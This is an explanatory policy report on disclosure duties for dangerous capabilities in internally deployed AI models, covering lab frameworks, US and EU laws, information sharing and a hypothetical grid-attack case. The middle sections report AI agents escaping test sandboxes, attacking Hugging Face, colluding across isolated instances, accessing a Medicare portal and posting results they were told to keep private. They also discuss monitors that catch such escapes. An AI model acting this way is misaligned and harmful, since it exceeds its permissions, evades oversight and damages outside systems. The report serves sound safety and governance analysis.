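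Neither ground mentions cyberattacks. If Lab A had copied this policy, it would have to report its grid-attacking model only if it concluded that the same skill made sabotage more likely. That conclusion would be reasonable, since a model that can take over a grid's control software can probably interfere with the systems that monitor it, but Lab A would be the one deciding. The internal grounds also omit chemical and biological weapons. If an internal model could help design a pathogen, that ability alone would not require Anthropic to report the model before releasing it, although Anthropic could choose to do so.

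The schedule also leaves a gap. If staff started using a model the day after a report's coverage date, Anthropic could publish that report 30 days later and the next one six months after that. The model would then go unreported for almost seven months. The later report would have to consider whether the decision to use the model still seemed reasonable.

A separate rule shortens this delay for the most worrying models. Once Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than every model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model. Anthropic calls this an off-cycle update.

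Anthropic's grounds for redacting a Risk Report include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and aims to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if the public version hides too much. Until July 2026, the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

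Outside review is required only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". "Highly capable" refers to the automation of AI research, as in Anthropic's commitments about competitors. A report is "significantly redacted" if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review even when these conditions are not met. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They cannot have a financial interest in the company.

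Under these rules, Lab A could redact most of a report on its grid-attacking model without needing a reviewer, because the ability to attack a grid does not make a model "highly capable". Read literally, the review rule also applies only to Risk Reports and not to off-cycle analyses, though an off-cycle analysis may well be the first thing the public reads about a dangerous internal model.

### OpenAI's and Google's rules

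OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about safeguards during development but promises to publish less. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. It also calls for additional safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level. However, OpenAI promises to publish test results only for "major deployments", so it might never publish results for a model that stays inside the company.

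Astra was the first real test of the Critical rule. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but Astra got there first. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it now required its strictest security for all work on Astra. Some training and testing met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI did not say whether these requirements met the Critical standard. If they did not, and if a model that "may" be Critical counts as Critical, the framework called for a complete halt.

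At High, the lower of its capability thresholds, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use only in the cybersecurity category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomed the attention to internal use but objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, which made the framework less of a commitment. OpenAI has since added some steps. It said in November 2026 that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release. It also now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

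Google's rules for internal use depend on the danger. For abilities that people might misuse, such as hacking, it requires protections on use only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough for its own staff. For misalignment and automated AI research, it also requires protections for "high-risk" internal use, such as building the company's security systems. Its recommended security for model weights applies even to undeployed models.

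If Lab A followed Google's framework, it would have to guard the weights, but the misuse rules would not require it to limit how employees used the grid ability. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* treats insiders as a greater risk, pointing out that researchers often work with versions that lack the usual protections, and that a malicious employee could use one to launch a cyberattack or steal the weights for a foreign government.

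### A timeline for Lab A

Suppose Lab A has copied Anthropic's policy and concludes that the grid ability significantly increases the danger of sabotage.

| Day | What happens | Who knows inside Lab A | Who knows outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lab A determines that the model has crossed its threshold | The testers and the executives who approved the determination | Nobody |
| 5 | 300 engineers start using the model | The engineers know that the model is powerful, but may not know about the grid test | Nobody, unless Lab A has made a confidential report |
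| 30 | Lab A publishes a redacted analysis | All staff know the outline; the testers and executives know the details | Lab B, grid operators and potential attackers know that the ability exists |
| 120 | Lab A releases the model with usage filters | The same people as on day 30 | Customers and Lab B can test the released version for themselves |

For the first 30 days, Lab B doesn't know about Lab A's result, so if it released its own model on day 20, it would have only its own tests to rely on. From day 30 it can copy the grid test, but for the next 90 days it has to trust Lab A's report of the result. Even after Lab A releases its model, the filters may prevent Lab B from reproducing that result.

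Grid operators have the same 90 days to look for weaknesses before customers get the model. But the engineers have been using it for 25 days by the time the operators hear of it. Lab A may also have to report its internal use to a government, on a separate timetable.

Lab A could also argue for a later deadline. Anthropic's 30 days run from the date it determines that it has an *internally deployed* model with the relevant risks. Nobody at Lab A is using the model internally on day 0, so Lab A could start counting on day 5 and publish on day 35.

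Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical level would need safeguards from day 0, or earlier if Lab A had expected the result, but the public might learn nothing until day 120. Under Google's framework, Lab A could delay the full assessment until shortly before day 120.

### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

Two disclosures by OpenAI in July 2026 showed that an unreleased model can harm others besides its owner, which makes the 115 days of internal use matter more.

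On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model that works on long tasks because of safety concerns. According to Transformer, the model had attracted attention in May for its mathematics. OpenAI had instructed it to keep some test results private, but the model accessed the internet without permission and posted them publicly.

The next day OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which had already reported an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, during a test of the models' hacking ability. The models got out of the test environment, ran code on Hugging Face's servers and accessed some private data. Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi* reports that OpenAI's investigation, published on 26 August, found that a research-only model called Internal Model 1 was central to the incident.

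In an independent investigation published the same day, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Some details of this reconstruction may be unreliable, because investigators reviewed the agents' records with AI tools that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

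The attack happened during a test of the models' capabilities. A threshold that applies at first internal use, or once the company has made a determination, would have taken effect too late. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level, so its rule about safeguards during development did not apply. Astra, the first model it placed at that level, was not involved in the attack, according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

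Gioino reports that OpenAI had deliberately left the models' usual safeguards off for the test. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. In August, it acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

Months before the attack, two employees warned executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so the models could come out on time. The Times saw the emails, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from unnamed employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and recognises that it needs to move faster.

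Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who often criticises the company, told the newspaper that poor security and sloppy training made the problem partly specific to OpenAI, although he thought other developers were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions.

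Better monitoring can reduce the danger. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this check itself, on an incident it had already studied, so the result is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be.

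Another incident occurred on 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The monitoring worked much faster than in July, but the model had already reached the internet. Internal use brings further risks because, as OpenAI acknowledges, employees can give a model access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages.

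Neither July incident came close to catastrophe, but Lab A cannot count "internal only" as a safeguard against the model's own actions unless it can show that its containment and monitoring work. It should have both in place before it runs the grid test, because a model that can take over control software might also act outside the simulated grid.

### Dating a determination

The timeline assumes a fixed day 0, but a company usually reaches its conclusion in stages. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. Help Net Security reported that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. It had already tightened its protections by then, which fits its framework's rule that work on safeguards starts once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. If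 OpenAI had promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of a determination, the deadline would have been 6 September or 1 October, depending on which date counted.

The ability may also exist long before anyone finds it. Suppose Lab A's model takes over a simulated grid in 2% of attempts. A test of 50 attempts would miss this ability 36% of the time. If engineers later gave the model 1,000 similar tasks, it would succeed at about 20, and Lab A would have been using a dangerous model without knowing it. Weak testing methods make it more likely that a test will miss an ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model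 can do.

A lab may delay a determination out of self-interest as well as honest uncertainty. Suppose Lab A gets its first positive result on day 0, but asks for a second test and then an outside opinion, and makes its determination on day 60. It can then publish on day 90 without breaking its policy, although its engineers have been using the model since day 5. If each day of internal use carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of an incident that harms outsiders, the chance of one before publication is 4.2%, compared with 1.2% if Lab A had made the determination on day 0 and published on day 30. Because each step would look reasonable, an outsider would find it hard to prove that Lab A was stalling.

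Anthropic announced Mythos 42 days after wide internal use began. Whether a gap of that length would break its current 30-day rule depends on when Anthropic reached its conclusion, not when staff started using the model. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That duty depended on comparing two of its own models, which is easier than judging whether a model can replace researchers.

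Incident reports have a similar weakness. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 but did not disclose it, later saying it did not amount to a security incident. On 16 September the company introduced rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of them to October 2025, about 11 months earlier. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the new rules give OpenAI six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. More complex cases can take longer. OpenAI's own teams classify the cases, so the most serious ones may take the longest to reach the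 public.

Lab A could make stalling easier to detect by recording the dates of the first result that suggested the ability, the first internal use, and the final determination. It should strengthen its protections on the date of that first result, because waiting for certainty would leave the model with the weakest protections during the period when the company knew the least about it.

### What redaction can protect

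Developers have good reasons to keep some findings confidential. A full account of Lab A's grid test might help criminals copy the attack, show thieves which weights are worth stealing, and reveal training methods that were expensive to develop.

Redaction works well against the risk that others will copy an attack. Lab A could publish that its model took over a simulated grid in 30 of 100 attempts, without human help and with its filters off. It could withhold the name of the control software, the flaws the model used and the records of each attempt. Lab B would then know enough to design its own test, but criminals would learn little about carrying out an attack. Lab A could share the withheld details privately with the software's maker.

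It also protects most trade secrets, because a test result reveals little about how a company trained its model. But rivals would learn that such a model is possible, which might persuade them to spend more on building one. Lab A cannot redact that information without redacting the finding itself.

Theft is harder to deal with, because publishing that the model can attack grids makes its weights attractive to thieves. Lab A should strengthen its security before day 30. If it cannot do so in time, it has a case for briefly delaying publication, but not for letting 300 engineers keep using a model it cannot protect.

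Redaction can also hide embarrassing results. Because Anthropic's list of grounds for redaction is open-ended, readers depend on the 200 employees, or on an outside reviewer when there is one, to notice a redaction that protects only the company's reputation. A published result can mislead even without redactions. Chan told reporters that, judging from the recent incidents, companies' published tests may not represent the conditions in which they use their models. If Lab A tested its model with the filters on but its engineers use a version without them, the analysis it publishes on day 30 will describe a safer model than the one they use. Lab A can state which version it tested without revealing any secrets.

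## Deciding whom to tell, when and in how much detail

The redacted analysis that Lab A publishes on day 30 will reach everyone at once, including potential attackers. Before then, Lab A can tell a regulator, an evaluation institute, other developers or the companies that run power grids. These groups need different details and can respond in different ways. The order matters too, because Lab A can't give anyone a head start once the public knows.

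### What each recipient can do

A regulator can question Lab A about its safeguards and warn other parts of government. For a threat to power grids, an agency other than the AI regulator may be the most useful. In an example from the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a company tells a government coordinator that its model can find and exploit software flaws. The coordinator alerts the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which checks the claim, then signs a contract with the developer and infrastructure companies to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

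A report to a government could prompt an investigation of Lab A or become evidence in a lawsuit. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. They also point out that the recipient may lack the skills to interpret a report or the security to protect it, so Lab A should ask about both before it sends anything sensitive.

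An evaluation institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can check whether the finding is real. Lab A's model took over one simulated grid in 30 of 100 attempts, but perhaps the simulation had an unrealistic weakness. If the institute built a different simulation and the model succeeded in 25 of 100 attempts, a regulator would have much better evidence. The main drawback is that more people gain access to a dangerous model. Lab A can limit this by letting the institute's staff run the test on Lab A's own computers, without giving them a copy of the weights.

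Other developers can test their own models. In the earlier calculation, a credible warning was enough to justify Lab B's grid test. The risk for Lab A is that a competitor speeds up its work or uses the warning as an excuse to relax its safeguards.

The maker of the control software can repair the flaws that Lab A's model used, and grid operators can install the repairs, disconnect exposed equipment and watch for attacks. To repair the flaws, the maker needs the same details that would help an attacker. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 companies and 87% with 200. Lab A should therefore give the full details only to the software's maker, and operators should get the repair when it is ready.

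By telling the public, Lab A can reach people it would never think to contact, such as small developers, foreign grid operators and independent researchers who might spot an error in the test. It also lets customers and legislators judge whether it is acting responsibly. But attackers learn that the ability exists, and Lab A can't take the information back.

Employees outside Lab A's management can also make these decisions. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The law does not protect an employee who posts the grid attack online.

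### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" and separately requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, copied this two-part structure. Illinois then enacted SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely following both laws' definitions and thresholds. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

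The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives more detailed deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

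| Law and duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | May the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests | Yes, to the legislature, governor, federal government and relevant state agencies |
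| California SB 53, internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests; only staff with a specific need to know | The section on passing on reports does not mention these summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority | Exempt from public-records requests | Yes, to other government bodies |
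| New York RAISE Act, internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | The same office | Exempt from public-records requests; authorised staff only | Yes, to other government bodies |
| Illinois SB 315, incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours in more urgent cases | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Check the enacted text | Check the enacted text |
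| Illinois SB 315, internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Regular intervals | State emergency management agency | Check the enacted text | Check the enacted text |
| EU AI Act, notification | A model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, or its developer learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Protected under Article 78 | Yes, between EU and national authorities, and to foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
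| EU AI Act and Code, incident report | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Protected under Article 78 | As above |
| EU Code, model report | Release of a model with systemic risk | Normally by the time of release | AI Office | Protected under Article 78 | As above |

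The Illinois deadlines come from two summaries, the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). A developer should not assume Illinois copied California's confidentiality rules word for word.

### Why a dangerous test result may not count as an incident

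California and New York count the same four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from a developer losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

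Lab A's finding meets none of these definitions. The model attacked a simulated grid because testers asked it to, and nobody was hurt. Even if the model had succeeded in all 100 attempts, Lab A would not have to file an incident report in either state.

The summaries of internal-use risk are more likely to cover the finding, because they depend on an assessment and do not require harm to have occurred. But they may arrive late. If Lab A sent its last quarterly summary to California the day before it made its determination, the next would be due about three months later. By then, 300 engineers would have used the model for about 85 days, and the public would have known about the ability for about 60 days. The law allows written updates "as appropriate", so Lab A could and should tell the state sooner.

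The duty also applies only to "any assessment" that a company makes, so Lab A could try to avoid it by never assessing its internal use. But SB 53 requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish frameworks explaining how they assess the risk from internal use, and to follow those frameworks. A company that promised an assessment in its framework and skipped it would therefore break the law.

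These reports may not reach the people who could act on them. California's law lets officials share incident reports with other government bodies, but does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. The reporting section, as published on Counsel Stack, also requires the office to limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. A California official who read about the grid attack might therefore be unsure whether the law allowed them to call CISA. New York's law expressly lets its office share both kinds of report with other government bodies. Neither law provides for passing a report to Lab B or to a privately owned grid operator.

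The public will learn even less from these reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that companies may redact what they call trade secrets from the incident reports that California shares with legislators and the governor. From 2027 the state must publish information about incidents each year, but it will combine the cases and remove the companies' names. New York's first yearly report is due in 2028 and may also include anything its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could use it to warn about a capability that has not yet caused an incident.

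New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is harder to postpone than California's 15-day deadline. The 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if managers have not formally determined that it has. If Lab A's model injured someone and staff had convincing records on Monday morning, Lab A would miss the deadline if it waited until Friday for a committee to confirm them. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when that was.

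The EU's notification duty applies earliest, since Lab A might know before training ends that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. If it planned to offer the model in the EU, it would then have two weeks to notify the Commission. But the notification concerns the model's scale and general capabilities, and Lab A could complete it before anyone had run a grid test. The Commission would see a fuller risk assessment in the model report, which is normally due by release on day 120. If the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted a real grid, a company following the Code would have to report it within two days of learning that its model was involved.

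When Lab A releases the model, SB 53 will require it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The lab may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. Giving the model to an institute mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so Lab A can seek a second opinion without having to publish the summary.

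Until release, Lab A can mostly stay silent about the model in public, but it can't lie. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a journalist asked on day 10 whether any of Lab A's models could attack critical infrastructure, Lab A could probably lawfully reply that it doesn't comment on unreleased models, but it could not lawfully answer "no".

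### The absence of a general federal duty

In September 2026, no general US law required developers to disclose a dangerous capability that had not yet caused harm. Merken and Scarcella list narrower rules that can apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about safety, for example by concealing known security weaknesses. All 50 states have laws on leaks of personal data. None of these rules would normally cover Lab A's test, which exposed no data and harmed nobody.

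Members of Congress had proposed federal reporting of dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. In October, *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, published by the Homeland Security News Wire, said the United States still had no general legal requirement to disclose every cybersecurity-related incident.

The same article describes stricter reporting rules in China that produce little public information. Since 2025, companies there have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. The Chinese developer Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed the list and said that future findings would appear in state databases. A developer can therefore have a legal duty to inform the government and still face restrictions on informing everyone else.

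### The Australian Medicare portal case

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. In October its chief strategy officer apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry for how the company had handled its agents' access to government websites. The officer also accepted that the company should have told the government sooner, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

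OpenAI took at least a month to learn what its agents had done, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay, because the clock starts when the company discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened. Shortening the first delay would require better monitoring.

If OpenAI had learned of the access on 31 August, California's 15-day limit would have given it until 15 September to report it, and New York's 72-hour limit until 3 September. But neither deadline would have applied unless the access met one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident, and unauthorised access to a website usually would not. Even if one had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell a state office in the United States, not the Australian government, whose systems the agents had entered.

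The affected organisation won't know to change passwords, examine its access records or check whether anyone else used the same route until someone tells it. If Lab A's model ever reached a real grid, Lab A should call the operator within hours, even if it didn't yet know how the model had got there, and send a fuller explanation later. Lab A can take longer to check a test result that has affected nobody.

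### Sharing between developers

The main channel for developers to warn one another is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief dated 12 May, describes a pilot among the six companies that were members in 2025.

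The agreement covers three types of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The second is threats to models, such as the methods of a group trying to steal weights. The third is "capabilities of concern", including the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Lab A's grid finding would fit the third type even though no incident has occurred.

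If Lab A and Lab B were both Forum members, Lab A would first check that the finding belonged to a covered category, then send it through the Forum's system. Lab B could use the finding only for listed safety purposes, including designing evaluations, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. It could not use the finding to justify weaker filters or to plan a competing product.

The Forum says information shared in the first year led to concrete safety improvements at its members, but it gives no examples or figures that outsiders could check. The agreement is also voluntary, so a company can join and still withhold its most worrying finding. The Forum plans to add other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments. Until a developer is included, it might never hear of a finding that its competitors have discussed in detail.

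The brief argues that information sharing and incident reporting should stay separate. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and aims to prevent harm, while incident reporting follows a particular event and usually goes from a company to an authority. The Forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs, because requiring companies by law to report every anomaly could overwhelm regulators with minor cases. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing automatically creates a duty to report to a regulator.

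That warning is plausible, and companies need to be able to discuss an uncertain result before they know what it means. But the Forum's members would have to file the reports themselves, so they have an interest in narrow reporting rules. The separation becomes dangerous if every large developer knows about a serious hazard and no regulator does.

### The vinyl chloride case

Something like this happened in the chemical industry in the 1970s. *Deceit and Denial* (2002), a history by Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, describes the case using internal company documents. Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC plastic. By 1972 Cesare Maltoni, an Italian scientist working for European producers, had found that it caused a rare liver cancer in rats at 250 parts per million, half the concentration then allowed in American workplaces.

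The European companies shared the results with American manufacturers, who promised to keep them confidential. In July 1973 representatives of the American industry met the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal agency that researches workplace hazards. According to Markowitz and Rosner, the representatives did not reveal Maltoni's results. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of the same rare cancer.

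Chemical companies have disputed this account, and a historian they hired for a lawsuit criticised its use of the documents. An earlier Italian study, at much higher concentrations, was already public, so the hazard was not completely secret. But the unpublished results mattered more for workers because they concerned an exposure level that American law allowed.

The comparison with AI is limited because Maltoni's rats had already developed cancer, while Lab A's simulated grid hurt no one. The confidentiality agreement is the closest parallel. If Lab A and Lab B sign one, it should expressly allow either company to tell a regulator about a serious danger without asking the other. Otherwise, Lab B could confirm the finding in its own model and still feel unable to tell the authorities why it had run the test.

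### Proposals for a clearinghouse

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposed a way to involve government earlier. "Dual-use" capabilities here are those that could seriously threaten public safety but might also help defenders. The proposal adapts a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a software flaw tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing.

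A "finder", such as a developer, government tester or independent researcher, would send a central "coordinator" evidence of a dangerous ability. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", such as government agencies and AI companies, who would verify them and respond. If Lab A reported the grid finding, the coordinator could send the technical details to CISA and a less detailed warning to Lab B, so Lab A would not have to work out who needed to know.

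The Federation of American Scientists estimated that such an office would initially cost $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, which works out to $8,000 to $80,000 per report. It suggested placing the office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was already receiving some test results from developers under a 2023 executive order. It also warned that a new administration might overturn the order's reporting rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the full system was never set up.

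A clearinghouse would also need a precise definition of a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that many of the experts they interviewed considered existing definitions too vague. If the definition is vague, developers afraid of penalties might report every slightly worrying result, while others might withhold an important one because they weren't sure legal protections covered it. For cyberattacks, a definition might require a report when a model completes a realistic attack on critical infrastructure without human help in at least one attempt. This would clearly cover Lab A's result but not a model's explanation of how a power grid works.

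### Responsible Reporting

Kolt and colleagues describe in more detail what each recipient should receive. Under their proposal, only government would get information about how a developer built its model, including its training data, hardware and known security weaknesses. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards. The aim is to let developers learn about a danger without learning another developer's training methods.

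The division is not always clear. A new way to stop a model from helping attackers is a safeguard, but it may also reveal how the developer trained the model. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and leave the exact boundary open. They also leave open whether developers should report, for example, a fixed number of days before release or when a model reaches a threshold.

Developers would receive information only if they also shared their own. This would stop a company from using others' results while keeping its own secret, but it could also exclude a developer whose model badly needs testing. Lab A should still warn that developer if the danger is serious enough.

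Under the proposal, some reports to developers and experts could omit the sender's name to protect the sender's reputation. This may offer little protection in a small industry. If six companies took part, Lab B would know that an anonymous report came from one of the other five, and might guess which one from the type of test. Kolt and colleagues suggest that trusted government bodies should receive the name in any case.

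Responsible Reporting would also require developers to pay a deposit when they join and return it gradually as they report in good faith. If legislators adopted the scheme, they could limit developers' legal liability for taking part and punish deliberate misreporting. They would have to draft the liability protection narrowly. For example, it could stop a plaintiff suing Lab A from using the fact that the lab made a report, but not protect Lab A if it then released the dangerous model with no safeguards. Responsible Reporting remains a proposal, although existing laws and the Forum's agreement contain some of its elements.

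### Coordinated pausing

A warning could also require its recipients to stop work. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme in which Lab A first tests its model for dangerous abilities. If the model fails, Lab A stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research. Lab B and other developers hear of the result and pause work on their own similar models. Lab A then investigates the ability, perhaps with outside help, and improves its safeguards. Each developer resumes only after meeting a safety standard.

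The scheme has four versions. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In another, they sign a contract that requires them to pause. A third gives one auditor access to all the companies' models and permission to warn the other companies when one company's model fails its tests. In the last, the law requires testing and pauses, and a regulator passes on the warnings and decides when work may resume.

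Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor a promising balance between what would help society and what companies might accept. Lab B would not have to trust Lab A's description of its own test, since the auditor would use consistent methods for both companies. But developers would be giving one organisation the power to halt projects worth billions of dollars. If there were several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might want its own model to fail a test so that its competitors would have to stop.

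The scheme also depends on deciding which models are "similar", but the paper sets no standard for this. Lab B's model might match Lab A's in size but have learned to use software tools in a completely different way. The paper also leaves the danger threshold undefined, although a low one could stop the industry every few weeks and a high one might never trigger a pause. METR's exercise in early 2026 resembled the shared-auditor version in that one organisation examined models at four companies, but it involved no agreement to pause.

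### What competition law allows

Competition law treats a safety warning differently from an agreement to stop selling something. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. They contrasted this technical information with prices, production levels and business plans. A warning that a model can attack power grids is similar enough to suggest that Lab A could share it with suitable precautions, although the agencies' statement was not about AI capabilities.

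Lab A should leave its release date, prices, customers and spending plans out of the warning, have a lawyer review it, and send the same version to every relevant developer. The Forum says its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but its members still have to keep to the agreed categories and uses.

A joint pause is riskier because competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they develop or sell, which could leave consumers with fewer products and higher prices. Alaga and Schuett suggest that separate agreements with a third party such as the Forum might avoid this problem, but they say they are not antitrust experts. Courts have sometimes treated parallel agreements with one intermediary as a single agreement between competitors, so using a third party may not be enough.

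Lab A can safely send Lab B the grid result and let Lab B decide for itself whether to pause. If the two labs wanted a binding promise to pause together, they would need specialist advice and perhaps a legal exemption. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that Congress could protect safety-related sharing, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, or that the Federal Trade Commission could state in a letter that it would not take action.

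### A disclosure plan for Lab A

Suppose Lab A's security is good enough to protect the model and no real grid has been affected. Lab A could then use the following schedule, counting from the day it determines that the model has crossed its threshold.

| Day | Recipient | What Lab A sends | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CISA and California's Office of Emergency Services | The result, test conditions, planned internal use, safeguards, release date and a contact available at all hours | Working attack code and training methods |
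| 1 | Maker of the control software | The flaws, affected versions and records of the attempts that used them | The model's name, training methods and release date |
| 3 | Evaluation institute | Supervised access to the model, the simulated grid and the full test records | A copy of the weights and the training methods |
| 7 | Lab B and other frontier developers | The type of ability, success rate, test conditions and advice on designing a similar test | The software's name, the flaws, records of attempts and all commercial plans |
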